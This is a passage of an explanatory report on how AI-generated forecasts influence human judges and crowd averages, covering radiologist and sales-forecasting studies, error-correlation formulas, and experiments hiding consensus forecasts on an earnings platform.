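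People can become more accurate with an AI's advice while losing knowledge that the AI lacks. Suppose an AI labels 80 of 100 images correctly. A person working alone gets 70 right, including 58 that the AI also gets right and 12 that it gets wrong. With advice, the same person agrees with the AI more often and gets 80 right, including 74 that the AI gets right and 6 that it gets wrong. The person gains ten correct answers overall but has half as many on the images the AI mislabels.

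Fügener and colleagues used their experimental data to simulate groups, and found that groups of people who had interacted with the AI were far less effective than groups without it. The same invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose each image has two possible labels, people make errors independently, and the images the AI gets wrong are all equally hard, as are the images it gets right. On the images the AI gets wrong, 60% of unaided people are right, so a majority vote of 25 of them is right about 85% of the time. With advice, only 30% are right, and the vote is right about 2% of the time. Over all 100 images, the unaided group gets about 96 right and the advised group about 80, no better than the AI alone.

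The result applies only partly to a panel that gives probabilities, because a label can't express partial confidence. Someone who is 65% sure that a picture shows a wolf, but only 45% sure after the AI calls it a dog, will answer "dog", and their vote won't show any of that doubt. A forecaster who makes the same shift will write 45%, which still shows most of their disagreement with the AI. A majority vote magnifies the loss, because it can flip when a modest share of people change their answers. Image classification therefore probably exaggerates how much information a forecasting panel loses when its members compromise with the AI, though it is a better guide to what happens when they copy the AI's probability.

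The two settings also differ in who has the relevant information. Everyone who classifies an image can see the whole image, so many people may notice what the AI missed, but perhaps only one member of the vaccine panel has heard from the inspector. Even if that member ignores the model and answers 20% instead of 60%, the average of the 25 answers falls by only 1.6 points. The low answer is useful mainly because the ministry may ask about it.

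Even with yes-or-no questions, whether people copy an AI's answer depends on the advice. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people usually kept a correct answer when a single model contradicted it. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, most people gave up a correct answer when three AIs agreed on the wrong one.

Fügener and colleagues suggest personalizing the AI's advice, and report that this works well for both individuals and groups. People who receive different advice, or advice on different cases, are less likely to make the same mistakes. A ministry might, for example, withhold the 60% from members who know about manufacturing, but it would have to know beforehand who is likely to have useful information. That is feasible when the information comes from a lasting specialism like toxicology, but hardly possible when it comes from a chance conversation with an inspector.

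### Counting shared evidence twice

People can also keep their own information but combine it badly with the model's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on this, with 227 professional radiologists. The experiment comes close to the test, described earlier, of whether a fact survives.

The radiologists estimated the probability that a patient had each of several chest conditions. They always saw the X-ray, and the experiment varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest radiologists, who judged the same cases from the X-ray and the history. They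 counted a condition as present if the average of the five experts' probabilities was above 50%.

The AI, a 2019 system called CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing the radiologists its probabilities reduced the average distance between their answers and the AI's by 18%, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Showing them the clinical history did significantly improve it, reducing their average error by 4%.

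The history helped the radiologists about as much with the AI's probabilities on the screen as without them; the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The benefit was small even without the AI, so a partial loss could have gone undetected, but there is no sign that the AI displaced what the radiologists learned from the history. They also kept examining the cases themselves, spending about 4% longer on each one when they had the AI's help. At every level of the AI's prediction, they gave higher probabilities to patients who had the condition than to those who did not, so their answers contained information that the AI's lacked.

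One group of 33 radiologists judged each patient under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. They moved towards AI probabilities on the screen but not towards those they had seen for the same patient in an earlier session. An organizer who shows a default by mistake might therefore get a fresh opinion by waiting and asking again, at least from people who judge as many cases as these radiologists did.

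To explain why the AI didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine evidence. It uses log odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up:

log odds of answer = b × evidence in the AI's prediction + d × log odds from own evidence

An ideal reasoner has b and d equal to 1 and counts the AI's prediction only as far as it adds to their own evidence. If b is smaller than d, people give the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. If they treat the AI's prediction as independent when it rests partly on the same evidence, they show "signal dependence neglect". The radiologists showed both. The estimate of d was close to 1, so in this model they gave their own evidence about its full weight.

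Signal dependence neglect is the double-counting that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* illustrates with a physician. The vaccine panel can show how it affects private information. Suppose the odds of approval start at even, and favourable news that everyone has read multiplies them by 1.5. The model's 60% forecast is based on the same news. The inspector's story then divides the odds by three, so a member who has read the news and heard the story should say 33%. The model's forecast adds nothing for that member because it is based only on the news.

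| How the member treats the model's 60% | With the inspector's story | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that it repeats the news | 33% | 60% |
| Treats it as new evidence, at half weight | 38% | 65% |
| Treats it as new evidence, at full weight | 43% | 69% |

The story divides the odds by three in every row, so it survives completely. The answers are wrong because the member counts the news one and a half times or twice. Giving the model too little weight helps here because it limits the double-counting. Members without private information make a mistake that is easier to spot. Their estimates match the model's at 60%, but they treat the match as confirmation and raise their estimates above 60%.

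Agarwal and colleagues show that AI help can't make someone worse off if their only error is giving it too little weight, because they move in the right direction and stop early. Someone who double-counts can move in the wrong direction, like the member who goes from 33% to 43%. The radiologists' results fit this. The AI improved their accuracy when it was confident that a condition was absent. It made them less accurate when its prediction was uncertain or when they would have confidently ruled out the condition without it. The gains and losses roughly cancelled. One plausible reason uncertain predictions reduced accuracy is that they often reflect an ambiguous shadow that the radiologist has already seen and explained.

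Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction or to the AI alone. Many more would go to radiologists with AI help if radiologists could correctly combine the AI's prediction with their own information. In a follow-up experiment on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded weakly to the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and less because they distrusted the AI. The best policy in that experiment was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the rest. Showing those people the AI's prediction added a negligible benefit.

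### The same weight whatever people know

The best weight to give a model's prediction is lower when a person has useful private information, such as the inspector's story. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people instead average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not they have such information. The paper calls this "naïve advice-weighting".

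Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A manager knows that a promotion will add 50 units to sales of the first, so the best forecast for it is 150. The manager knows nothing special about the second, so its best forecast remains 100. But the manager slightly misjudges ordinary demand, and without the algorithm would have predicted 160 and 120. Averaging the manager's and algorithm's forecasts gives 130 and 110. The first is 20 units too low because it leaves out part of the promotion, and the second is 10 units too high because it includes part of the manager's error. No constant weight on the algorithm would fix both forecasts, since a higher weight loses more of the promotion and a lower one adds more of the manager's error.

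Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment in which people could see an algorithm's predictions while they predicted demand for 20 products. People tended to use a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it used them. In a third, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced the error by 34%.

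That approach would suit a panel. Instead of asking for a probability, the ministry could list the model's main sources and ask each member what they know that isn't on the list, and by how many points it should change the model's forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to prefer such a question. A person's complete forecast includes random error about everything, including matters the algorithm already handles well. Asking only how far the algorithm should adjust for what it lacks avoids that part of the error. In the example, the manager would answer "50" and "0".

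Agarwal and colleagues told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray and showed them 50 examples of its output, yet the radiologists still treated its predictions as independent evidence. A list of features may be enough when a person's private information is a separate fact, like a promotion. It helps less when the person and the AI have drawn on the same image or the same news, and the person doesn't know how the AI used it. The inspector's story is closer to the first case, while a member's general sense that the regulator has become stricter is closer to the second.

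### What company forecasters add to a default

Companies have asked staff to revise computer-generated sales forecasts for decades, and they know what the actual sales were. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) collected 66,068 product sales forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer for *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*. Software extrapolated past sales each month at the manufacturers and each week at the retailer. Staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production then met to agree the final forecast, so this was a default-first procedure for groups. They changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts at the manufacturers, and between 8% and 14% at the retailer.

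If an adjustment contains information, it should at least go in the right direction more than half the time. The table below shows how often small and large adjustments did so, along with the median percentage error of the forecasts before and after adjustment. "Large" means above the median size for adjustments in the same direction at the same organization.

| Adjustment | Small: right direction | Large: right direction | Error before | Error after |
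|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Large adjustments contained more information than small ones in every row. Fildes and colleagues treat the size of an adjustment as a sign of how reliable the staff thought their information was. If they are right, the staff could tell strong information from weak. The manufacturers' small upward adjustments were hardly better than chance, and the retailer's were worse.

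The retailer's upward adjustments show that people's information can survive a revision that makes the forecast worse. The large ones went in the right direction 61% of the time, so staff evidently had some useful information. But across all its upward adjustments, 51% went the wrong way and 32% went the right way but too far, and the median error doubled. Even at the manufacturers, where upward adjustments reduced the median error, the mean error rose from 29% to 40% because some were much too large. Optimism is the most likely cause, since staff who are planning a promotion tend to expect it to work, and a forecast agreed in a meeting can also reflect what colleagues hope to sell.

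Downward adjustments did better, but not all of the improvement came from private information. For the products that the retailer's staff adjusted downward, repeating the previous week's sales would have given a median error of 14.7%, compared with 20.9% for the staff and 25.0% for the software. Some of these adjustments may therefore have corrected an obvious weakness in the software. The manufacturers' downward adjustments are better evidence that staff had private information, since they were more accurate than both the software and the previous month's sales, which had a median error of 25.2%.

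*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four such companies and reports that adjustments improved average accuracy in three. Larger adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) adds that the forecasters usually felt they had good reasons for their changes and were too confident that the changes would help.

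Later work is less encouraging about whether forecasters use their private information well. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. They found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Forecasters seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. Their adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products.

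Adjustments can also be judged by their effect on profit rather than accuracy. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a large field experiment at a spare-parts chain. Letting merchants override the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the algorithm alone. The paper notes that more accurate forecasts need not mean higher profits. Merchants may, for instance, know which errors would be expensive, which is also private information but wouldn't show up in a measure of average error.

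We can't tell from these records what staff knew and failed to use, because nobody wrote down a forecast before seeing the software's. The records do suggest that people who change a default often add noise along with whatever they know. The software was much cruder than a current AI model. Its forecasts didn't account for promotions or the weather, so staff had plenty of room to improve on them. A panel member who revises a forecast from a model that was given the news has less room to improve it, and a small adjustment made for no particular reason is even more likely to be noise.

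### When people never form a view

Radiologists and sales staff have to work on a case whatever the default is, but other people may stop working on a question once they see an answer. Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them answer "I don't know". They chose an AI model that usually got these questions wrong, so that relying on it couldn't count as sensible delegation.

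According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to the AI's advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The fall in accuracy means that some people who would have remembered the right answer gave a wrong one, but the larger change was among people who would have admitted they had no answer and instead passed on the AI's with some confidence. The AI was an extreme case because it was nearly always wrong, and participants had no way to know how bad it was, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence of what a good model would do. The near-disappearance of "I don't know" is more worrying for a panel. Forecasting forms rarely offer that option, so a member with no opinion must enter some number, and the default is the easiest.

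A good model may make this more likely. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Mollick, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI. This isn't inevitable, since the radiologists slowed down slightly when they had an AI's help. But they had to examine an image and complete a detailed report for every patient, whereas a panel member can submit 60% without opening any documents.

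### Lost or only misweighted

The evidence that people misweight their own information is stronger than the evidence that they lose it. The radiologists kept what they knew but double-counted the information they shared with the AI. People who predicted demand kept a fixed fraction of what they knew, and the retailer's staff overstated what they knew. In all three cases, people's answers still differed from the default in ways that depended on what they knew, so someone who understood the pattern could correct for much of the misweighting, as pivoting aims to do.

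People's own information is more likely to be lost when the answer is a choice between labels, when several models agree, or when accepting the default takes less effort than forming an opinion. Small pieces of information are also more likely to be lost. Suppose ten members of the panel each know a different minor reason to doubt approval, worth about three points, and each decides that three points aren't worth arguing over. Each decision is reasonable, and the record of small adjustments in companies even supports it. But the ministry sees ten answers of 60% and learns none of their reasons. It could have inferred from ten answers of 57%, each with a different reason, that the chance of approval was probably well below 57%.

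## When a shared estimate helps or harms the crowd average

A panel can lose some private information and still forecast better if the model's estimate removes more error than it adds. A short formula combines the four factors that determine whether it does: the error members share beforehand, each member's individual error, the model's accuracy, and how far members move towards its estimate.

### Shared error and individual error

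Error here, as in the calculation of the best weight for one person, is the distance from the fully informed probability (40% for the vaccine), not from the regulator's decision. Chance in that decision adds an average of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to everyone's Brier score, even a perfect forecaster's. The rest of the average score is the squared distance between the forecast and 40%, and advice can change only that part.

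Each member's error has a shared part, perhaps from news stories they have all read, and an individual part, perhaps from misremembering the regulator's record. Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, worked out what happens to the two parts when someone averages the earnings forecasts of n financial analysts. The individual errors partly cancel and the shared error doesn't:

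squared error of the average = shared variance + individual variance / n

Here a variance is the average squared error over many questions. Disagreement among the analysts reflects only their individual errors, so analysts who all believe the same false story can agree closely and be badly wrong.

Now suppose every member gives the model a weight of w. Then

member's error = (1 − w) × (shared part + individual part) + w × model's error

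Averaging the answers shrinks the individual parts as before, but the model's error is the same in every answer, so none of it cancels. If the model's error is unrelated to the members' errors,

crowd's squared error = (1 − w)² × (shared variance + individual variance / n) + w² × model variance

The size of the panel appears only in the first term.

### Twenty-five people and one model

Suppose the shared error of the 25 members has a standard deviation of 0.05 (5 percentage points), their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the model's error has a standard deviation of 0.10. The variances are then 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.01.

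Without the model, one member's typical error is √(0.0025 + 0.04) = 0.206, and the typical error of the 25-member average is √(0.0025 + 0.04/25) = 0.064. The model is about twice as accurate as one member but less accurate than the average.

The best weight for each person to put on the model's estimate is 0.0425 / (0.0425 + 0.01) = 0.81, which cuts that person's error from 0.206 to 0.090. If everyone uses this weight, the squared error of the ministry's crowd forecast is 0.19² × 0.0041 + 0.81² × 0.01 = 0.0067, so its typical error rises from 0.064 to 0.082 even though each person's error falls by more than half. About 98% of the crowd's squared error then comes from the model.

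| Weight on the model | One member's error | Crowd's error | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.064 | 10.4 |
| 0.29 (best for the crowd) | 0.149 | 0.054 | 7.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.115 | 0.059 | 3.7 |
| 0.58 | 0.104 | 0.064 | 2.7 |
| 0.81 (best for each person) | 0.090 | 0.082 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.0 |

To find the best weight for the crowd, the same rule applies with the crowd's variance in place of one person's, which gives 0.0041 / (0.0041 + 0.01) = 0.29. With this weight, the crowd's error would be 0.054, lower than that of either the unaided crowd or the model, but each member's own error would be 0.149 instead of 0.090.

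The working paper *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* describes the same problem, in which an AI's opinion can end up overrepresented in the experts' average because its help is valuable to each of them. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) had proved in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast* that financial analysts' mean forecast similarly gives too much weight to shared information and too little to what each analyst knows privately. On the vaccine panel, the model's 60% influences all 25 answers, while the inspector's story influences only one.

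Reweighting the final answers can't fully correct for the effect of a shared estimate. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that any weight on a forecast applies to both its shared and its private information. To separate them, an organizer needs additional data, such as the members' first estimates, which pivoting uses.

### The effective number of independent judges

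The last column of the table gives the number of independent judges, each as accurate as a member at that weight, whose average would be as accurate as the panel's. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are together worth a smaller number of independent ones. When all the members are equally accurate,

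effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two members' errors. For the unaided panel, ρ is 0.0025 / 0.0425, or about 0.06, so the 25 members are worth 10.4 independent judges. At the individually best weight, ρ is 0.82 and they are worth 1.2.

The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel. This limit is 17 for the unaided panel and 1.2 for the advised one.

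A panel of AI judges can be worth far fewer independent judges than it contains. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were used to check product labels and were worth about 2.6 independent ones.

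Better models don't necessarily solve the problem of shared errors. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had language models infer facts about their teammates in cooperative tasks. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three observers using the same model would all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. The stronger model made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them were made by every copy.

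### The condition for harm

Write C for the unaided crowd's variance and M for the model's. The advice makes the crowd worse when

(1 − w)²C + w²M > C

Subtracting (1 − w)²C from both sides leaves w²M > (2w − w²)C, and dividing by w² gives

M > C × (2 − w) / w

When people give the model's estimate a weight of 0.3, it makes the crowd average worse only if the model's variance is more than 5.7 times the crowd's. The threshold falls to 3 times at a weight of 0.5, about 1.5 times at 0.81, and 1 when everyone copies the model. In the example, the model's variance is 2.4 times the crowd's, so the advice helps up to a weight of 0.58, which is twice the best weight for the crowd, and harms beyond that.

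People who underweight advice can unintentionally protect the crowd average. The average weight of 0.2 to 0.3 found in advice-taking studies, which psychologists have criticized as too low, would be close to ideal for this panel. The pathologists' weight of 0.44 would also improve the average, while 0.65, the highest in the city-manager experiment, would make it slightly worse.

Whether the advice helps depends on the size of the panel. With the same people, model and weight of 0.81, a panel of three would improve from 0.126 to 0.084. The advice helps panels of up to nine people and harms larger ones, because a larger panel's average is already more accurate without it.

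The result also depends on how much error the members share at the start. The example is unusually favourable to the unaided crowd, because its members' errors have a correlation of 0.06, below the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as usual for human forecasters. If the members were just as accurate individually but their errors had a correlation of 0.2, their unaided average would have an error of 0.099, and the same advice would reduce it to 0.083. The advice starts to help rather than harm at a correlation of about 0.125. That is within Spiro's range, so the ministry can't tell from arithmetic alone whether individually sensible advice-taking will help or harm a typical panel of 25 with this model.

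The model's accuracy matters just as much. The next table uses the original panel again, whose unaided error is 0.064, and assumes that each member gives each model the weight that is best for that member's own accuracy.

| Model's error | Each member's weight | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.047 |
| 0.064 (same as the unaided crowd) | 0.91 | 0.059 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.082 |
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.108 |
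| 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.098 |

If the model is as accurate as the unaided crowd, the weighting that is best for each member lowers the crowd's error to 0.059, even though members give their own estimates only 9% of the weight. The most harmful model is about as accurate as a single member, so people move halfway towards it although it is much less accurate than their average. A very inaccurate model does slightly less damage because sensible people mostly ignore it.

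When members use their individually best weights, the condition for harm becomes

M / C > k / (k − 2)

where k is the effective number of judges before anyone sees the model. Here k is 10.4, so the model does harm if its error is above 0.071. A panel worth two independent judges or fewer can't be harmed in this way at all.

Improvements in AI have therefore changed whether a shared estimate is likely to help or harm. In Spiro's data, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084, and the best of three models from the GPT-4o generation had 0.161. Luck affects both scores equally, so the gap of 0.077 arises because the model was further from a fully informed forecast, and it implies a typical model error of at least 0.28. The models were given only each question's title and background. If the community had moved far towards their estimates, its average would have become less accurate.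 The best bots in summer 2026 were on a par with a team of professionals, which puts them close to the second row of the table.

### Why less diversity is not proof of harm

An exact identity connects the crowd's accuracy to the differences between its members. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply it to groups of AI forecasters:

crowd's squared error = members' average squared error − diversity

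Diversity here is the average squared distance between each member's answer and the crowd average. People usually apply the identity to outcomes, but it holds for any target, including the fully informed probability.

| | Members' average squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.0425 | 0.0384 | 0.0041 |
| Model with error 0.10 | 0.0081 | 0.0014 | 0.0067 |
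| Model with error 0.064 | 0.0037 | 0.0003 | 0.0034 |

*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) states that group accuracy rises if diversity falls more slowly than average individual error. Both models remove nearly all the diversity in the members' estimates. With the less accurate model, the members' average error falls by 0.0344 and diversity by 0.0370, so the crowd average becomes less accurate. With the more accurate model, error falls by 0.0388 and diversity by 0.0381, so the crowd average improves even though less diversity remains.

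The error of a crowd's average depends on both how accurate the individual answers are and how much they differ. If an experiment reports only that AI assistance made answers more alike, or only that it made individuals more accurate, readers can't tell whether it improved the crowd average.

Advice can make a crowd's average worse even if the crowd still beats its members. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than that of a member chosen at random. The advised panel meets this definition, with an error of 0.082 against 0.090 for a random member, although the advice made its average worse. Any simple average does so when each member is equally likely to be chosen, because diversity can't be negative. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that even a group of sports bettors whom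 experimenters had biased was wise in this sense, though not particularly accurate. Researchers who want to detect harm from a model have to compare the crowd's average with what it would have been without the model.

That comparison needs a lot of data if it relies on real outcomes. For questions with a fully informed probability of 40%, the unaided panel's expected Brier score is 0.2441 and the advised panel's is 0.2467. This difference of 0.0026 is small compared with the variation due to luck. Even if the same panel answered every question both ways, it would take roughly 5,000 questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error, so a season of a few dozen forecasts couldn't reveal it.

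Shared errors can be useful in settings other than averaging. Beaumaster and Schrater consider two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If a plan fails when either belief is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and only 20% with fully shared ones. If it fails only when both are wrong, sharing the errors raises the failure rate from 4% to 20%. An average is more like the second case, because members' errors can offset one another only if they differ.

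### Where the formula is only approximate

Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the fully informed chance of a disaster is 3%, people can be at most 3 points too low, but many can be 20 points too high. Their individual errors then don't cancel, and the average is too high even if they have no sources in common. A decent model may help more on such questions than the formula suggests. The example is better suited to chances near the middle of the scale.

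People also give the model different weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, fitted a model of belief updating to an experiment in which people judged whether news stories were true, with an AI's verdict on display. A majority gave the AI less weight than was warranted, and a minority followed it regardless of their own impression. Such differences can have little effect on the crowd's mean. If 20 of the 25 members copy the model and five ignore it, the crowd's error is 0.083, compared with 0.081 if everyone uses a weight of 0.8. The unequal panel would do better if the five who ignored the model were the ones with useful private information.

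A median is well protected against a few people copying a model, but it has no protection when a majority do. Once 13 of the 25 members have copied the 60%, the median is 60% whatever the other 12 write, and the crowd's error is the same as the model's, 0.10.

The formula also assumes that members don't see one another's answers. Lu and colleagues analyse people who give yes-or-no judgments in turn, after seeing the AI's verdict and all earlier judgments. If the AI is at least as accurate as one person's impression, a rational first person follows it. The second person learns nothing new from that answer and so follows the AI too, as does everyone after them, which means their unanimous answers reflect only the AI's opinion.

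The assumption most likely to fail is that the model's errors are unrelated to people's. When the two are positively correlated, members who move towards the model add to an error that the crowd average already contains. Suppose the model's error has a correlation of 0.6 with the panel's shared error. The best weight for each individual to put on the model rises slightly, to 0.85, and if everyone uses it, the crowd's error is 0.090 instead of 0.082. The best weight for the crowd falls from 0.29 to 0.14, and using it reduces the crowd's error only from 0.064 to 0.063. At a correlation of 0.82, the crowd should ignore the model.

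Models and people do seem to share some biases. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average. On technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models were too high by 24.9 points and the human forecasters by 25.0. Across five subject areas, the models' biases and the forecasters' biases had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models had learned people's biases from what people wrote. But with only five areas, the correlation could be due to chance, and it disappeared in the smaller set of later questions. Byun and Wilder found a smaller overlap, 0.22, for survey experiments.

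Members who consult different models share less of any one model's error. If 25 members were split evenly among five models, each as accurate as the one in the example, and the models' errors were independent, the crowd's error at a weight of 0.81 would be 0.038. With the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found between models, it would be 0.074, which is still worse than using no model. The models would improve the crowd's average only if the correlation were below about 0.5. Spiro measured errors against outcomes, so the chance in each outcome counts as error shared by all the models and inflates the 0.77. The true correlation could be above or below 0.5.

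Newer models still make similar forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues tested five models on 113 Metaculus questions and searched for the best team of five forecasts. Excluding Grok 4 hurt the team's performance the most, although it ranked only third on its own, because its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable, so replacing either barely affected performance. A panel divided between those two would have gained little diversity.

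## What experiments and platforms show about AI-assisted crowds

Long before researchers showed crowds an AI's estimate, they showed crowds numbers drawn from the members' own answers, such as the average. These older experiments are a useful comparison because the average contains nothing the crowd didn't already know, so showing it can only change how much each member's knowledge counts.

### When people see one another's answers

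Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders took place in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for answers near the truth. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers. On another two they saw the group's average after each round, and on the last two they saw everyone's answers from all earlier rounds.

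Seeing others' answers made the students' estimates much more alike without significantly changing the crowd's error. Lorenz and colleagues consider this harmful for two reasons. As the answers bunched together, the truth ended up nearer the edge of their range, which would mislead an outsider who used the range as a guide. The students also became more confident, although the crowd's estimates had not improved.

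The second complaint is weaker than it looks. A crowd's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, which measures the crowd's diversity. If diversity fell and the crowd's error didn't change, the members' average error must have fallen, so the typical student had some reason to feel more confident.

The crowd's error fell slightly, especially when students saw averages, which a few enormous guesses had inflated. For Switzerland's population density, the true figure was 184 and the median first guess was 130, but the mean was 2,644. Most students guessed too low, so seeing an average that was far too high moved their guesses closer to the truth, much as the arbitrary low anchor improved estimates of hotel prices in Rome.

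Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, replied that the effect depends on who sees whose answers. They put people in online groups of 40 and asked them, for example, how many calories a meal contained or what percentage of a crowd wore hats. Each person answered, then twice saw the average answer of their contacts and revised. In "decentralized" groups, everyone had four contacts. Measured in standard deviations of the first answers to the same question, the spread of answers across 13 of these groups fell from 0.96 to 0.55, while the average error of the group mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62. The error fell in 12 of the 13 groups.

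If everyone in such a group moved the same fraction of the way towards their contacts' answers, the group mean would not change, because each person's first answer would influence four others equally. The mean can improve only if some people move more than others. The more knowledgeable students in Yaniv's research gave advice less weight, and if the same happened here, the mean would have moved towards the better-informed members' answers.

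Becker and colleagues also ran "centralized" groups, in which 39 people saw only the answer of one person in the middle. If everyone gives a weight of 0.3 to what they see, the central person's first answer makes up 31% of the group mean after one revision, up from 2.5%. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports that influence made these centralized groups less accurate.

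A panel that sees a model's 60% has the same layout, with the model in the middle. But an organizer chooses a model for its record, whereas the person in the middle was there by chance and was probably no better than anyone else. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that, even among people, the effect depends on the combination of how centralized the influence is and how the first estimates are distributed.

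### Hiding the consensus on an earnings platform

On many forecasting platforms, people answer one after another, and each can see the average so far. Suppose three members of the vaccine panel would say 20%, 40% and 60% if they worked alone, for an average of 40%. If they instead answer in that order, and the second and third each move halfway to the average of the earlier answers, the second says 30%, and the third sees an average of 25% and says 42.5%. The panel's average falls to about 31%, because the first member's original estimate now has 62.5% of the weight and the third member's only about 17%.

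If each member's own estimate is typically 20 points off, with independent errors, looking at earlier answers reduces the typical error to 14 points for the second member and 13 for the third. But it makes the panel's average less accurate, typically 13.6 points off instead of 11.5.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Users could normally open a page showing the current consensus and everyone's forecasts before making their own. For 59% of earnings announcements in past data, the average forecast of users who hadn't opened the page was more accurate than the average of users who had. Because users who skip the page may differ from those who read it, Da and Huang arranged with Estimize to hide others' forecasts from randomly chosen users in 2015.

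They paired each of these "blind" forecasts with one made within 24 hours by a user who could see the full page, and compared the two kinds across 103 earnings announcements with at least 15 pairs each. Users who saw the page were individually more accurate, by about a fifth of a cent per share, and the standard deviation of their forecasts was 11% lower. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the others in 62 of the 103 cases.

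The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001 for that result, which seems too small, because a fair coin tossed 103 times comes up heads at least 62 times in about 2% of attempts. A count of wins also doesn't show how much better the blind average was. Still, the individual and crowd results point in opposite directions, as expected from the arithmetic.

A pilot covering 13 companies tested something close to an own-first procedure. Users entered a blind forecast, then saw the consensus and could revise. They moved about 53% of the way to the consensus, giving more weight to advice than people do in most laboratory experiments. The average of their blind forecasts was significantly more accurate than the average of their revised ones for ten companies and significantly less accurate for two. Recording people's own estimates first therefore did not prevent revision from making the crowd average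 less accurate for most of the companies.

Estimize began hiding the consensus from everyone in November 2015. Da and Huang found that its forecasts became more accurate over the following year, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

Even blind users could see the consensus of Wall Street analysts, so the experiment removed one shared number and left another. A ministry would do much the same if it hid a model's estimate from members who all read the same news.

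The Estimize consensus is less useful to show people than a good model's estimate. It consists of forecasts that the final average will include anyway, so moving towards it counts the early ones twice. A model's estimate may contain information that the panel lacks, and people who move towards it can add more information to the average than they remove. Da and Huang's result is the best guide to what happens when the model's estimate contains no such information.

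### A chat assistant and 991 forecasters

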